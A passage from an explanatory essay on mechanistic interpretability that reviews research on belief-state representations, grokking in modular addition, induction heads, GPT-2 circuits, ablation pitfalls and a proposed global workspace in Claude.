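- They repeated the analysis on earlier checkpoints. The fractal appeared gradually, and the error fell as the network got better at predicting letters.

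In Mess3, however, different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next letter, so a network that stored only those probabilities would pass the same test. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that prints two random digits, followed by a 1 if the two differ and a 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the first digit doesn't help predict the second, but an ideal predictor still has to remember it because it is essential for predicting the third.

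In the network trained on this process, distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-digit probabilities accounted for only 31%. This is good evidence that the network kept information it would need later. But the regression failed on each layer alone and worked only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. If any part of this network has the function of tracking the belief, that part is spread through all the layers.

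The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be recoverable as a weighted sum of the network's activations. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer for the three-digit process that predicts perfectly, but linear regression does not recover the beliefs from its activations. The linear pattern is therefore a discovery about what gradient descent tends to produce.

### Does the network use the belief?

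Finding the belief in the activations doesn't show that it affects the output. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states. A regression recovered the correct beliefs about as accurately from untrained transformers as from trained ones, and a record of the last four symbols did as well or better. Even an untrained network passes on information about recent symbols, and in these processes the recent symbols nearly determine the belief.

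Shai and colleagues' checkpoints partly answer this, since they show that training improved the match for Mess3. X found better evidence by replacing an activation with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. In the processes where the symbols gave the clearest evidence of the hidden state, this reduced the mismatch between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the chosen state from 0.785 to 0.323, where zero is a perfect match. Inserting the average for a wrong state raised the mismatch to 0.938. When the symbols gave little evidence of the state, the choice of which state's average to insert made no difference.

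Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, re-examined the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They tried to shift the network from one belief to another along the directions found by ordinary regression, but the output barely changed. The output did depend on the network's beliefs, but through different directions.

A formula explains how regression can go wrong here. For a direction in activation space, the regression assigns a weight of

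covariance with the belief / (variance along the direction + penalty)

and ordinary regression has no penalty. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5. Its weight is 0.2. Another direction hardly varies at all, with a covariance of 0.00001 and a variance of 0.000001, and its weight is 10. The regression therefore relies heavily on a faint signal that the rest of the network may ignore. With a penalty of 0.1, the second weight falls to about 0.0001, while the first hardly changes.

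When Emneby and colleagues added a penalty to the regression, its error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, but the error in steering the output was about 110 times smaller. The penalised directions were also fairly close to those found by a separate method, which searches directly for what controls the output. Shai and colleagues were thus right that the network has usable beliefs, but their near-perfect fractal came from a type of regression that can pick the wrong directions. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's size by its effect on steering, so the result still depends on intervening in the network.

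### What one attention head should do

A prediction about the whole residual stream doesn't assign a function to any particular component. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, came closer to doing so by including the limits of an attention head in the calculation. The exact rule for updating a belief works through the symbols in order, using each result in the next step. A single head can't do this because it can only add up separate contributions from the symbols, each multiplied by a non-negative weight.

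The two-state machine illustrates the best sum of separate contributions. A 1 moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, a change of 0.3. After one more step the change is 0.24, and after two it is 0.192, because the possibility of switching multiplies it by 0.8 at each step. A head that adds these contributions should therefore give each earlier digit 0.8 times the weight of the one after it. For a 1 followed by a 0, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, which is close to the exact belief of 0.42. For two 1s the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, so a later part of the network has to turn it into the exact belief of 0.92.

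Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The attention weight on a symbol shrank by a constant factor with each step of distance, and this factor matched the one calculated from the process. The weight hardly depended on which symbols were in the text. The attention head's outputs formed a different fractal from the correct beliefs, and the next layer of neurons transformed the first fractal into the second.

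The researchers had noticed the shrinking weights before they worked out the full theory, so that match is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand would have been. But the theory also implies that one attention head isn't enough for some processes. If the two-state machine switched states with probability 0.9 at each step, a 1 would be evidence for state A now, for B at the next step and for A again at the step after that. The contributions would alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce because its weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues trained networks on the equivalent version of Mess3. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well than networks with two, in which one head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

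This is one of the best design-fit analyses of a network component, because the constraint comes from how attention works and changing the process changed the number of heads as the theory required. In Mess3, each hidden state has its own letter. The match is close when that letter's probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, but it gets gradually worse outside this range. Its details also break down if the first layer has many heads.

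### More complicated processes and larger models

Sometimes more than one design would let a network predict perfectly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with three-dimensional hidden states, into one stream of symbols. A network could keep one belief about all the combinations, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each process, which would take only 5 × 2 = 10. Both designs predict equally well, so the loss doesn't favor either. The trained networks used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

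The researchers then added a dependence between the processes, so that separate beliefs no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training. The best predictor would therefore have been the wrong thing to look for in an early checkpoint.

Large language models can also predict hidden processes that appear in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six freely available models 20,000-symbol sequences from 40 such processes. At the best layer, regression explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs on held-out symbols. It explained almost none when the researchers shuffled the beliefs.

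Balcells and colleagues also replaced the model's belief at the last ten symbols with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, and inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But a belief already contains a prediction about the next symbol. In the two-state machine, changing b from 0.2 to 0.7 also changes the chance of a 1 from 0.32 to 0.62, so the experiment can't show whether the network uses the belief or the next-symbol probability. Some of their processes avoid this problem because different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. In these processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the probabilities could account for. It is still unresolved whether this extra information affects later predictions.

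The researchers invented most of the 40 processes for the study, so training did not shape any component specifically to track one of those.

For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity looked like a belief about three or more possibilities. Five of the 13 candidates predicted the model's output better as a mixture than their best single feature did. Only one of these, which seemed to concern first, second and third person, also gave promising results when he used it to steer the text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. He had to guess what each candidate represented after finding it, instead of calculating the design first.

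### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a fixed number p. If p is 13, the numbers run from 0 to 12, and 9 + 7 is 3 because 16 is 3 more than 13. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the others. The network often memorises the training pairs first, then learns to answer the remaining pairs correctly much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

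Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this task. The method turns addition into rotation:

1. Place each number x on a circle at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p, and record the cosine and sine of the angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of places around the circle between one number and the next.
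2. Multiply these values to find the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the answers next to the correct one score almost as well. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and combine the scores. The table shows the average scores when p is 13.

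| Frequencies used | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| All six (1 to 6) | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 |

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the method to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. The rotation circuit grew steadily while the network still seemed only to memorise. Once the circuit was in place, training removed the memorising components. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have explained this as competition between the two circuits, with a penalty on large weights favouring the more efficient one.

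Nanda and colleagues discovered the rotation method by reverse-engineering a trained network. Morwani and colleagues later derived it in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), which asked why a network should use these cosines. Their answer is based on the margin, the difference between the score of the correct answer and the score of the best wrong one. Once a network answers every question correctly, making all its weights larger lowers the usual loss further, because it widens the differences between scores. If training also penalises large weights, even slightly, the best network is the one with the largest margin for weights of a given total size.

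The derivation makes strong assumptions. The network has a single layer of hidden neurons and no attention, and each neuron squares the sum of its inputs. There are enough neurons to form the best solution, and the training data include every pair of numbers. The penalty is vanishingly small and adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes. Developers usually use the sum of the squared weights instead.

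Under these assumptions, Morwani and colleagues proved that in the best network each neuron's weights follow a cosine of a single frequency. Squaring is useful because

(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + cos² wb + 2 cos wa cos wb

and the last term equals cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)). It therefore contains the angle of the sum. Other neurons with shifted cosines cancel the terms that the network doesn't need.

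They also proved that the best network uses every available frequency, which is 56 of them when p is 113. The table above suggests why, since the margin is largest when all the frequencies contribute. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) reports four networks trained with p = 113 that each relied on only three or four frequencies, such as 16, 30 and 56. The derivation gives the right shape for the weights but the wrong number of frequencies. The theorem still holds, because these networks did not meet its assumptions, but it can't fully explain networks that researchers train in the usual way.

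*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) removes one of the unusual assumptions by showing that similar cosine weights also work in a network whose neurons turn negative values into zero. It proves that a wide enough network of this kind will almost certainly add correctly, but not that these weights are the best ones.

### The clock and the pizza

Cosines in the weights are not enough to identify the method a network uses. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that a researcher should also find the products that combine one number with the other. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had already shown why in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some networks seemed to use the rotation method, which the researchers called the clock. Others placed the numbers on circles in the same way but then processed them differently, using a method the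 researchers called the pizza.

According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a clock network multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to get the angle of their sum, whereas a pizza network adds the coordinates. Adding them is like finding the point halfway between two hours on a clock face. The pairs 1 and 5 and 7 and 11 both add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, but the first pair's halfway point lies in the direction of 3 and the second's in the direction of 9. A pizza network therefore has to treat opposite directions as equivalent to get the right answer, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

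The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The point halfway between 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so the network can't tell what the sum is. In symbols, adding the horizontal coordinates gives

cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

The second factor contains the answer, but the first makes the signal weak when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. The network then has to rely on circles with other frequencies, where the same numbers are closer together.

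A researcher who only checked how well the clock formula fitted a network's scores could easily miss this difference. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated by the pizza method, and that the pizza formula explained the same share of the variation in artificial scores generated by the clock method.

Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by a weakness that only the pizza method has. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends heavily on the distance between the two numbers. They therefore measured how much that score varied among pairs the same distance apart, as a share of its total variation. This share was 0.85 in a network they identified as a clock and 0.17 in one they identified as a pizza.

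How much the difference matters depends on how finely we describe the computation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same procedure when described more generally. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. In one pizza network with p = 59, for example, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The clock and the pizza can share this procedure even if they build these responses differently. Predicting which pairs will give weak scores still requires the finer description.

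### Multiplying in groups

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which in mathematics is a set of things that one can combine and undo according to fixed rules. The ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Doing one shuffle and then another is the same as doing some third shuffle, and a network can learn to output the third shuffle from the first two.

One can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a table of numbers, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices to combine group members. In their account, the network multiplies ρ(a) and ρ(b), the matrices for a and b, to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal. The score is highest when c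 is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula reduces to the clock's cosine.

This proposal has the appeal of Barlow's calculation, because one general solution covers many tasks. Some of the evidence was impressive. The weights closely matched the matrices the theory required. In one network trained on shuffles of five cards, removing the matching parts of the computation raised the loss from almost zero to about 21. The formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the scores of networks trained on modular addition, but only 46% to 68% for networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon.

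Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond the same way to every member of a coset, which is a certain kind of subset of the group. For example, the shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. A network can combine facts about which cosets the shuffles belong to without multiplying matrices. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the next moves the card in third place to fifth, the combined shuffle moves the top card to fifth. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole shuffle.

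Stander and colleagues also showed why the earlier evidence looked convincing. A neuron that responds only to cosets can have exactly the mathematical pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as a sign of matrices. The resulting scores also tend to rise and fall with the trace, and deleting the relevant weights would do serious damage under either explanation.

The two accounts disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices to reach its answer. Stander and colleagues looked for this step in the layer where it should have happened and found no evidence of it, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. This favours the coset account of their networks, but it doesn't settle the question for every network that could be trained on the task.

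Margin maximisation doesn't settle the dispute either. Morwani and colleagues extended their derivation to other groups and found that the best features are combinations of the entries of these matrices, but a neuron that responds only to cosets can also be such a combination. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) includes a lemma about functions that meet both descriptions.

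That paper also tests explanations more strictly, by turning them into proofs that the network answers a certain share of questions correctly. An explanation that leaves out much of what the weights do will not yield a useful guarantee. These proofs gave strong guarantees for some trained networks but not others, so the explanation combining the two accounts is probably still incomplete.

### An optimum for behaviour

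All these studies look inside the network. Rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, instead explains behaviour as a good solution to a problem, given limited resources, without specifying how the mind or machine carries it out. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) applies this method to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt.

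Suppose we train a model to predict coin tosses using only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and another that lands heads 80% of the time, and then show it six heads and four tails. A model that has memorised the two coins should give heads a probability of 0.76, because the tosses are much more likely to have come from the 80% coin. A model that has learned to estimate any coin's bias, and starts with every bias equally likely, should give 0.58. Each prediction is optimal under a different assumption about which coins exist.

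Wurgaft and colleagues treat a model's output as a weighted average of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. If the model above gave each strategy equal weight, it would predict 0.67. The weights change during training, depending on how well each strategy explains the data and how complicated it is. This let them predict the behaviour of small transformers very accurately throughout training without looking at the networks' parameters.

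Memorising and generalising strategies can share parts of a model, even when they compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers trained transformers on a task that a model could solve either from its prompt or from what it had stored in its weights. The two strategies shared some circuitry, and developing one could help the other. The models eventually settled on a mixture of both. This makes it hard to divide such a model into a memorising component and a generalising component, with training strengthening one at the expense of the other.

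We can still use an optimum for behaviour to work out what information to look for. In the coin example, the memorising strategy depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so it gives the same prediction, 0.76, after three heads and one tail as after six heads and four tails. The generalising strategy depends on both counts, so it gives 0.67 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. If a model's predictions follow the generalising strategy, both counts must affect its output. A researcher can look for them in the activations, change one, and check whether the prediction changes by the right amount. We can't tell from the calculation whether one attention head, several heads or the whole network does the counting.

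## How well do the jobs assigned to parts of language models hold up?

Nobody can calculate the best design for predicting Internet text, as Barlow could for an insect's eye, so researchers who study language models usually start with a component and try to infer its job. They record what the component responds to, remove it, and read its weights, then propose a job that would explain the results. Most of this evidence concerns the component's causal role, meaning what it contributes to some ability of the model. To show that the job fits the training objective, they also need evidence that doing it lowers the loss on ordinary text.

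The best-known cases come from old, very small models. The most studied is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Researchers number its layers and heads from 0, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer.

### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

The induction circuit described earlier, which predicts "Art" after "Prior" when "Prior Art" has already appeared, needs two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Art" carries the information that "Prior" came before it. When "Prior" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, gives most of its attention to that position and raises the score of the word there, "Art".

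Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads have a much broader job, producing most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts words late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the loss on the 50th word or word piece minus the loss on the 500th.

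They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. (A gain of 0.4 means giving the correct word about 1.5 times the probability.) One-layer models formed no induction heads and never learned much from context. When they changed the architecture so that a single head could also use information about the preceding word, one-layer models learned from context and deeper models did so sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

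The removals are evidence of a causal role. There is also good evidence that the job fits the objective, because Olsson and colleagues defined the ability as a reduction in loss, and the jump was large enough to see in the overall training loss. They also argued that, because text often repeats itself, a model should predict better if it can find what followed the current word last time, and that a longer text gives it more cases to draw on.

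The job assigned to induction heads also causes some errors. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" during the jump because they now expected "Dursley" again. If training gave induction heads a function, this error is a by-product of that function.

Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning there as medium and correlational. They noted that the jump in in-context learning during training might have come when the models learned to combine layers in general, which would have made other useful mechanisms possible too. Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also did more than copy. One helped to translate between English, French and German, and another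 matched lines of text that followed the same abstract pattern.

Later work supports part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that induction heads play a causal role in larger models, but only for sequences designed for the study.

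Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that the weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. These results explain how the head forms as well as what it does, although ordinary training is much more complicated.

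### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the components of GPT-2 small that identify who receives something in a sentence. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of their sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, but the two studies may have scored the answers differently.

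Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads signal that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

They found these heads by replacing activations with those from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

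The researchers measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The difference was 3.56 for the whole model, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When they replaced the activations of all the heads outside the circuit with averages, 87% of the difference remained.

The circuit did less well on a stricter test of whether it is complete. If it is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage to both. Removing random sets of heads did similar damage, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two. Some of what the model does on this task must therefore happen outside the circuit.

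The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. Since it relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

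All this evidence concerns causal roles. Choosing the right name lowers the loss on sentences of this kind, but the researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, so the results don't show what the heads do in the rest of the training text. The circuit itself also gives reason for caution. It includes two induction heads, but here they mark the position of the first "John" instead of predicting that a sequence will continue. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the correct answer *less* likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

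### One head across ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested head 10.7 on a large collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They found that its job is more general and not specific to names. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

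The first check used the head's weights. For 85% of the words and word pieces in the vocabulary, attending to an item put that item among the ten whose scores fell most. For 96%, a prediction of the item made the head attend to it more than to any other item.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing the head's whole direct effect on the output. They calculated the share of the effect that copy suppression explains as

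1 − (change in predictions when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the whole direct effect is gone)

Averaged over the web text, leaving only copy suppression changed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing head 10.7's whole effect, so copy suppression's share of the effect was 76.9%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because similar ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although head 10.7 had the highest share.

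McDougall and colleagues also measured the loss. Head 10.7 lowers it on average, and copy suppression alone preserved 82% of this benefit. But the head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. It can still be useful if the improvements are larger. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 0.9 and "war" 0.05, and the head changes these to 0.5 and 0.25. If the next word is "war", the loss falls by 1.61. If it is "love", the loss rises by 0.59. The head lowers the average loss if "love" is correct less than about 73% of the time.

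This is closer to a design-fit analysis than the study of the name circuit is, because it links a specific job to the objective on the kind of text the model was trained to predict. It doesn't establish why the head formed. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may have formed to stop earlier layers from copying too readily, or to reduce overconfidence in general. The head does make the model less overconfident, which fits the second reason, but it could do so even if it formed for the first. They point out that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it helps the finished model, and propose using training checkpoints to see whether the head appears at the same time as the copying it suppresses.

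### How ablation can mislead

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, other heads changed what they were doing, and the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the name movers do almost nothing.

Suppose the name movers add 3 to the difference and copy suppression subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the name movers also removes most of the prediction that copy suppression acts on, so the −1 goes to 0. If backup heads then add 1.9, the total falls by only 0.1, to 1.9, instead of by 3. The loss of copy suppression accounts for 1 of the 2.9 points of compensation, about a third. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

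Most of the rest came from backup heads, which copy names but normally attend to them less when the name movers are already copying them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having spares. Dropout isn't needed to explain copy suppression, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of it in models trained without dropout. A head that isn't a spare can still compensate for damage by doing its usual job.

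Ablation can also mislead when one component has several jobs. If removing a head harms a model's translations, that doesn't show that the head is for translation, because the same head may also continue repeated sequences and mark the positions of names. A researcher who tests only translation would miss the damage to those other jobs.

The choice of test prompts caused this problem with head 10.7. On sentences about Mary and John, its job seemed to be suppressing the correct name. On repeated random sequences, it also suppresses the continuation an induction head would predict. Copy suppression explains both results, but neither set of prompts would have shown how the head behaves in ordinary text.

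The result of removing a component also depends on what replaces its activation. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the activations' average value. But averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because every sentence repeated one. To remove that information, they had to average over sentences with three different names.

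### Testing the methods on a known design

Neuroscientists have similar problems when they infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damaging it. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammers. She finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, and correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but this explains very little about how the computer works.

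Jonas and Kording carried out a real version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the processor from an early Atari games console, which has about 3,500 transistors, then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 each stopped only one.

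Those 186 include the "Donkey Kong transistors" mentioned earlier. They are parts of general circuits, such as those that add numbers, and are not specialised for any game. One game happened to need them and the others did not. Recording activity was no better, since some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although none of the examples that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting it.

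A processor differs from a brain in that engineers designed it, its parts are all alike, and it has little of the brain's ability to recover from damage. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be careful about generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that most of these differences should have made the processor easier to understand. If so, methods that fail on the processor need some other justification for their use on the brain.

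Jonas and Kording's experiment was also a crude use of ablation. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and they recorded only whether the first picture appeared. They say the results would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the processor was carrying out. Researchers can do this with a language model, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed only the names in a sentence. Jonas and Kording add that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have looked for them. This is a good argument for design-fit analysis, because working out what a task requires gives the investigator something specific to look for.

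A similar check is possible for neural networks whose circuits are already known. Olsson and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in a small two-layer transformer by reading its weights, and ablations of similar models agreed with their account. Researchers tested an explanation in the opposite direction with the hand-built curve detectors described earlier, by constructing the circuit and comparing its behaviour with that of the trained one.

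These cases were fairly easy. Wang and colleagues describe a harder one, in which an imaginary model has two identical circuits. A researcher who finds one could easily miss the other, because each performs perfectly by itself. The researcher would discover the mistake only by removing the first circuit from the whole model and finding that the model still worked. GPT-2's backup heads suggest that a similar problem could arise in real models.

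### Attribution graphs

Recent work on larger models often uses features (combinations of neuron activations) rather than whole heads as components. Using an 18-layer model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on a particular prompt affect one another and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

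According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, when Claude writes rhyming verse, it first selects the word that will end a line, then writes a line that leads to it. The proposed job of the features that represent this word is to guide the choice of the words before it. This is a causal claim, so researchers can test it by changing those features and checking whether the rest of the line changes too.

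Such planning could lower the loss on poetry, since the rhyming word limits which earlier words make sense. But a graph for one prompt doesn't show that training produced the features for this purpose, or that they do the same thing elsewhere. A fitting label is also weak evidence, because even networks with random weights can have interpretable features. To connect a feature with the objective, researchers would need to measure how its proposed job changes the loss across a large sample of training text, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

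### A global workspace in Claude?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic assigned a job to a much larger part of a model. They based their proposal on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run separately in the human brain, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. They argue that some of Claude's representations do a similar job to this workspace, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

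To find these representations, they calculated a direction in activation space for each item in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that item, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts so that the direction would not depend on one context. They then described the workspace's contents at any point as a combination of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

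In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The direction for "Soccer" was active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also divided the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped the inside part for that of another concept, the new answer was among the model's top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part had this effect in 5% of trials, and the effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace. This is good evidence that the representations in the workspace have a special causal role in what the model reports.

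Representations in the workspace also seem to be involved in silent reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the workspace, followed by "seven" in later layers. Other information can affect the output without entering the workspace. For example, the word "adjective" was absent from the workspace when Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but it appeared when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. With the workspace suppressed, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

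Gurnee and colleagues also point to three structural signs of a workspace. These representations have this role only in the middle layers, few of them are active at once, and their directions connect more widely than other directions do with the weights of earlier and later components.

This resembles an argument from design fit, because the researchers give a reason why a workspace would be useful. If a model writes an intermediate result once in a common format, many later components can read it. But they took their list of properties from a theory of human consciousness instead of deriving it from the task of predicting text with a transformer. Such a derivation might give the best number of concepts to keep active, or the layers where a shared format would help most, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. The comparison with the brain gives no such predictions, so it is hard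 to say how close a match would count as success.

Some of the match is also unsurprising. Engineers designed the residual stream so that every layer can read what earlier layers have added, which is already a form of broadcasting. The researchers also chose directions for their average effect on the output, so we would expect these directions to connect strongly with later components. Their wide connections with earlier components and their role in silent reasoning are better evidence, because the selection method doesn't guarantee them.

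The model also lacks some features described in the original theory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and that information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does in the brain. They are unsure whether representations compete for the workspace as sharply as they do in people.

Anthropic invited comments from two of the theory's main developers, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, when they discussed it with one of its authors. This probably improved the experiments, but it means the comparison with the theory was not entirely fixed in advance.

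The strongest support comes from a new prediction. If the model uses the same representations for speaking and for silent reasoning, then training it in what to say should also change how it reasons silently. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, which an explanation that covered only the model's reports would not have predicted. Concepts such as "honest" appeared in the workspace, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

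The result supports the proposed causal role but doesn't show why the workspace formed. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the workspace at successive checkpoints and measuring the loss on ordinary text. If it formed because it helps with reasoning, the loss should rise most on words that take several steps to predict, and this effect should appear as the workspace develops.

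## Does the same goal produce the same part when training is repeated or altered?

Fish and dolphins both have fins, but they evolved them separately, since dolphins descend from land mammals with legs. Biologists count this as evidence that fins are for swimming. The bones in a human arm and a bat's wing are also alike, but people and bats inherited them from a common ancestor, so the similarity isn't evidence that writing and flying need the same bones.

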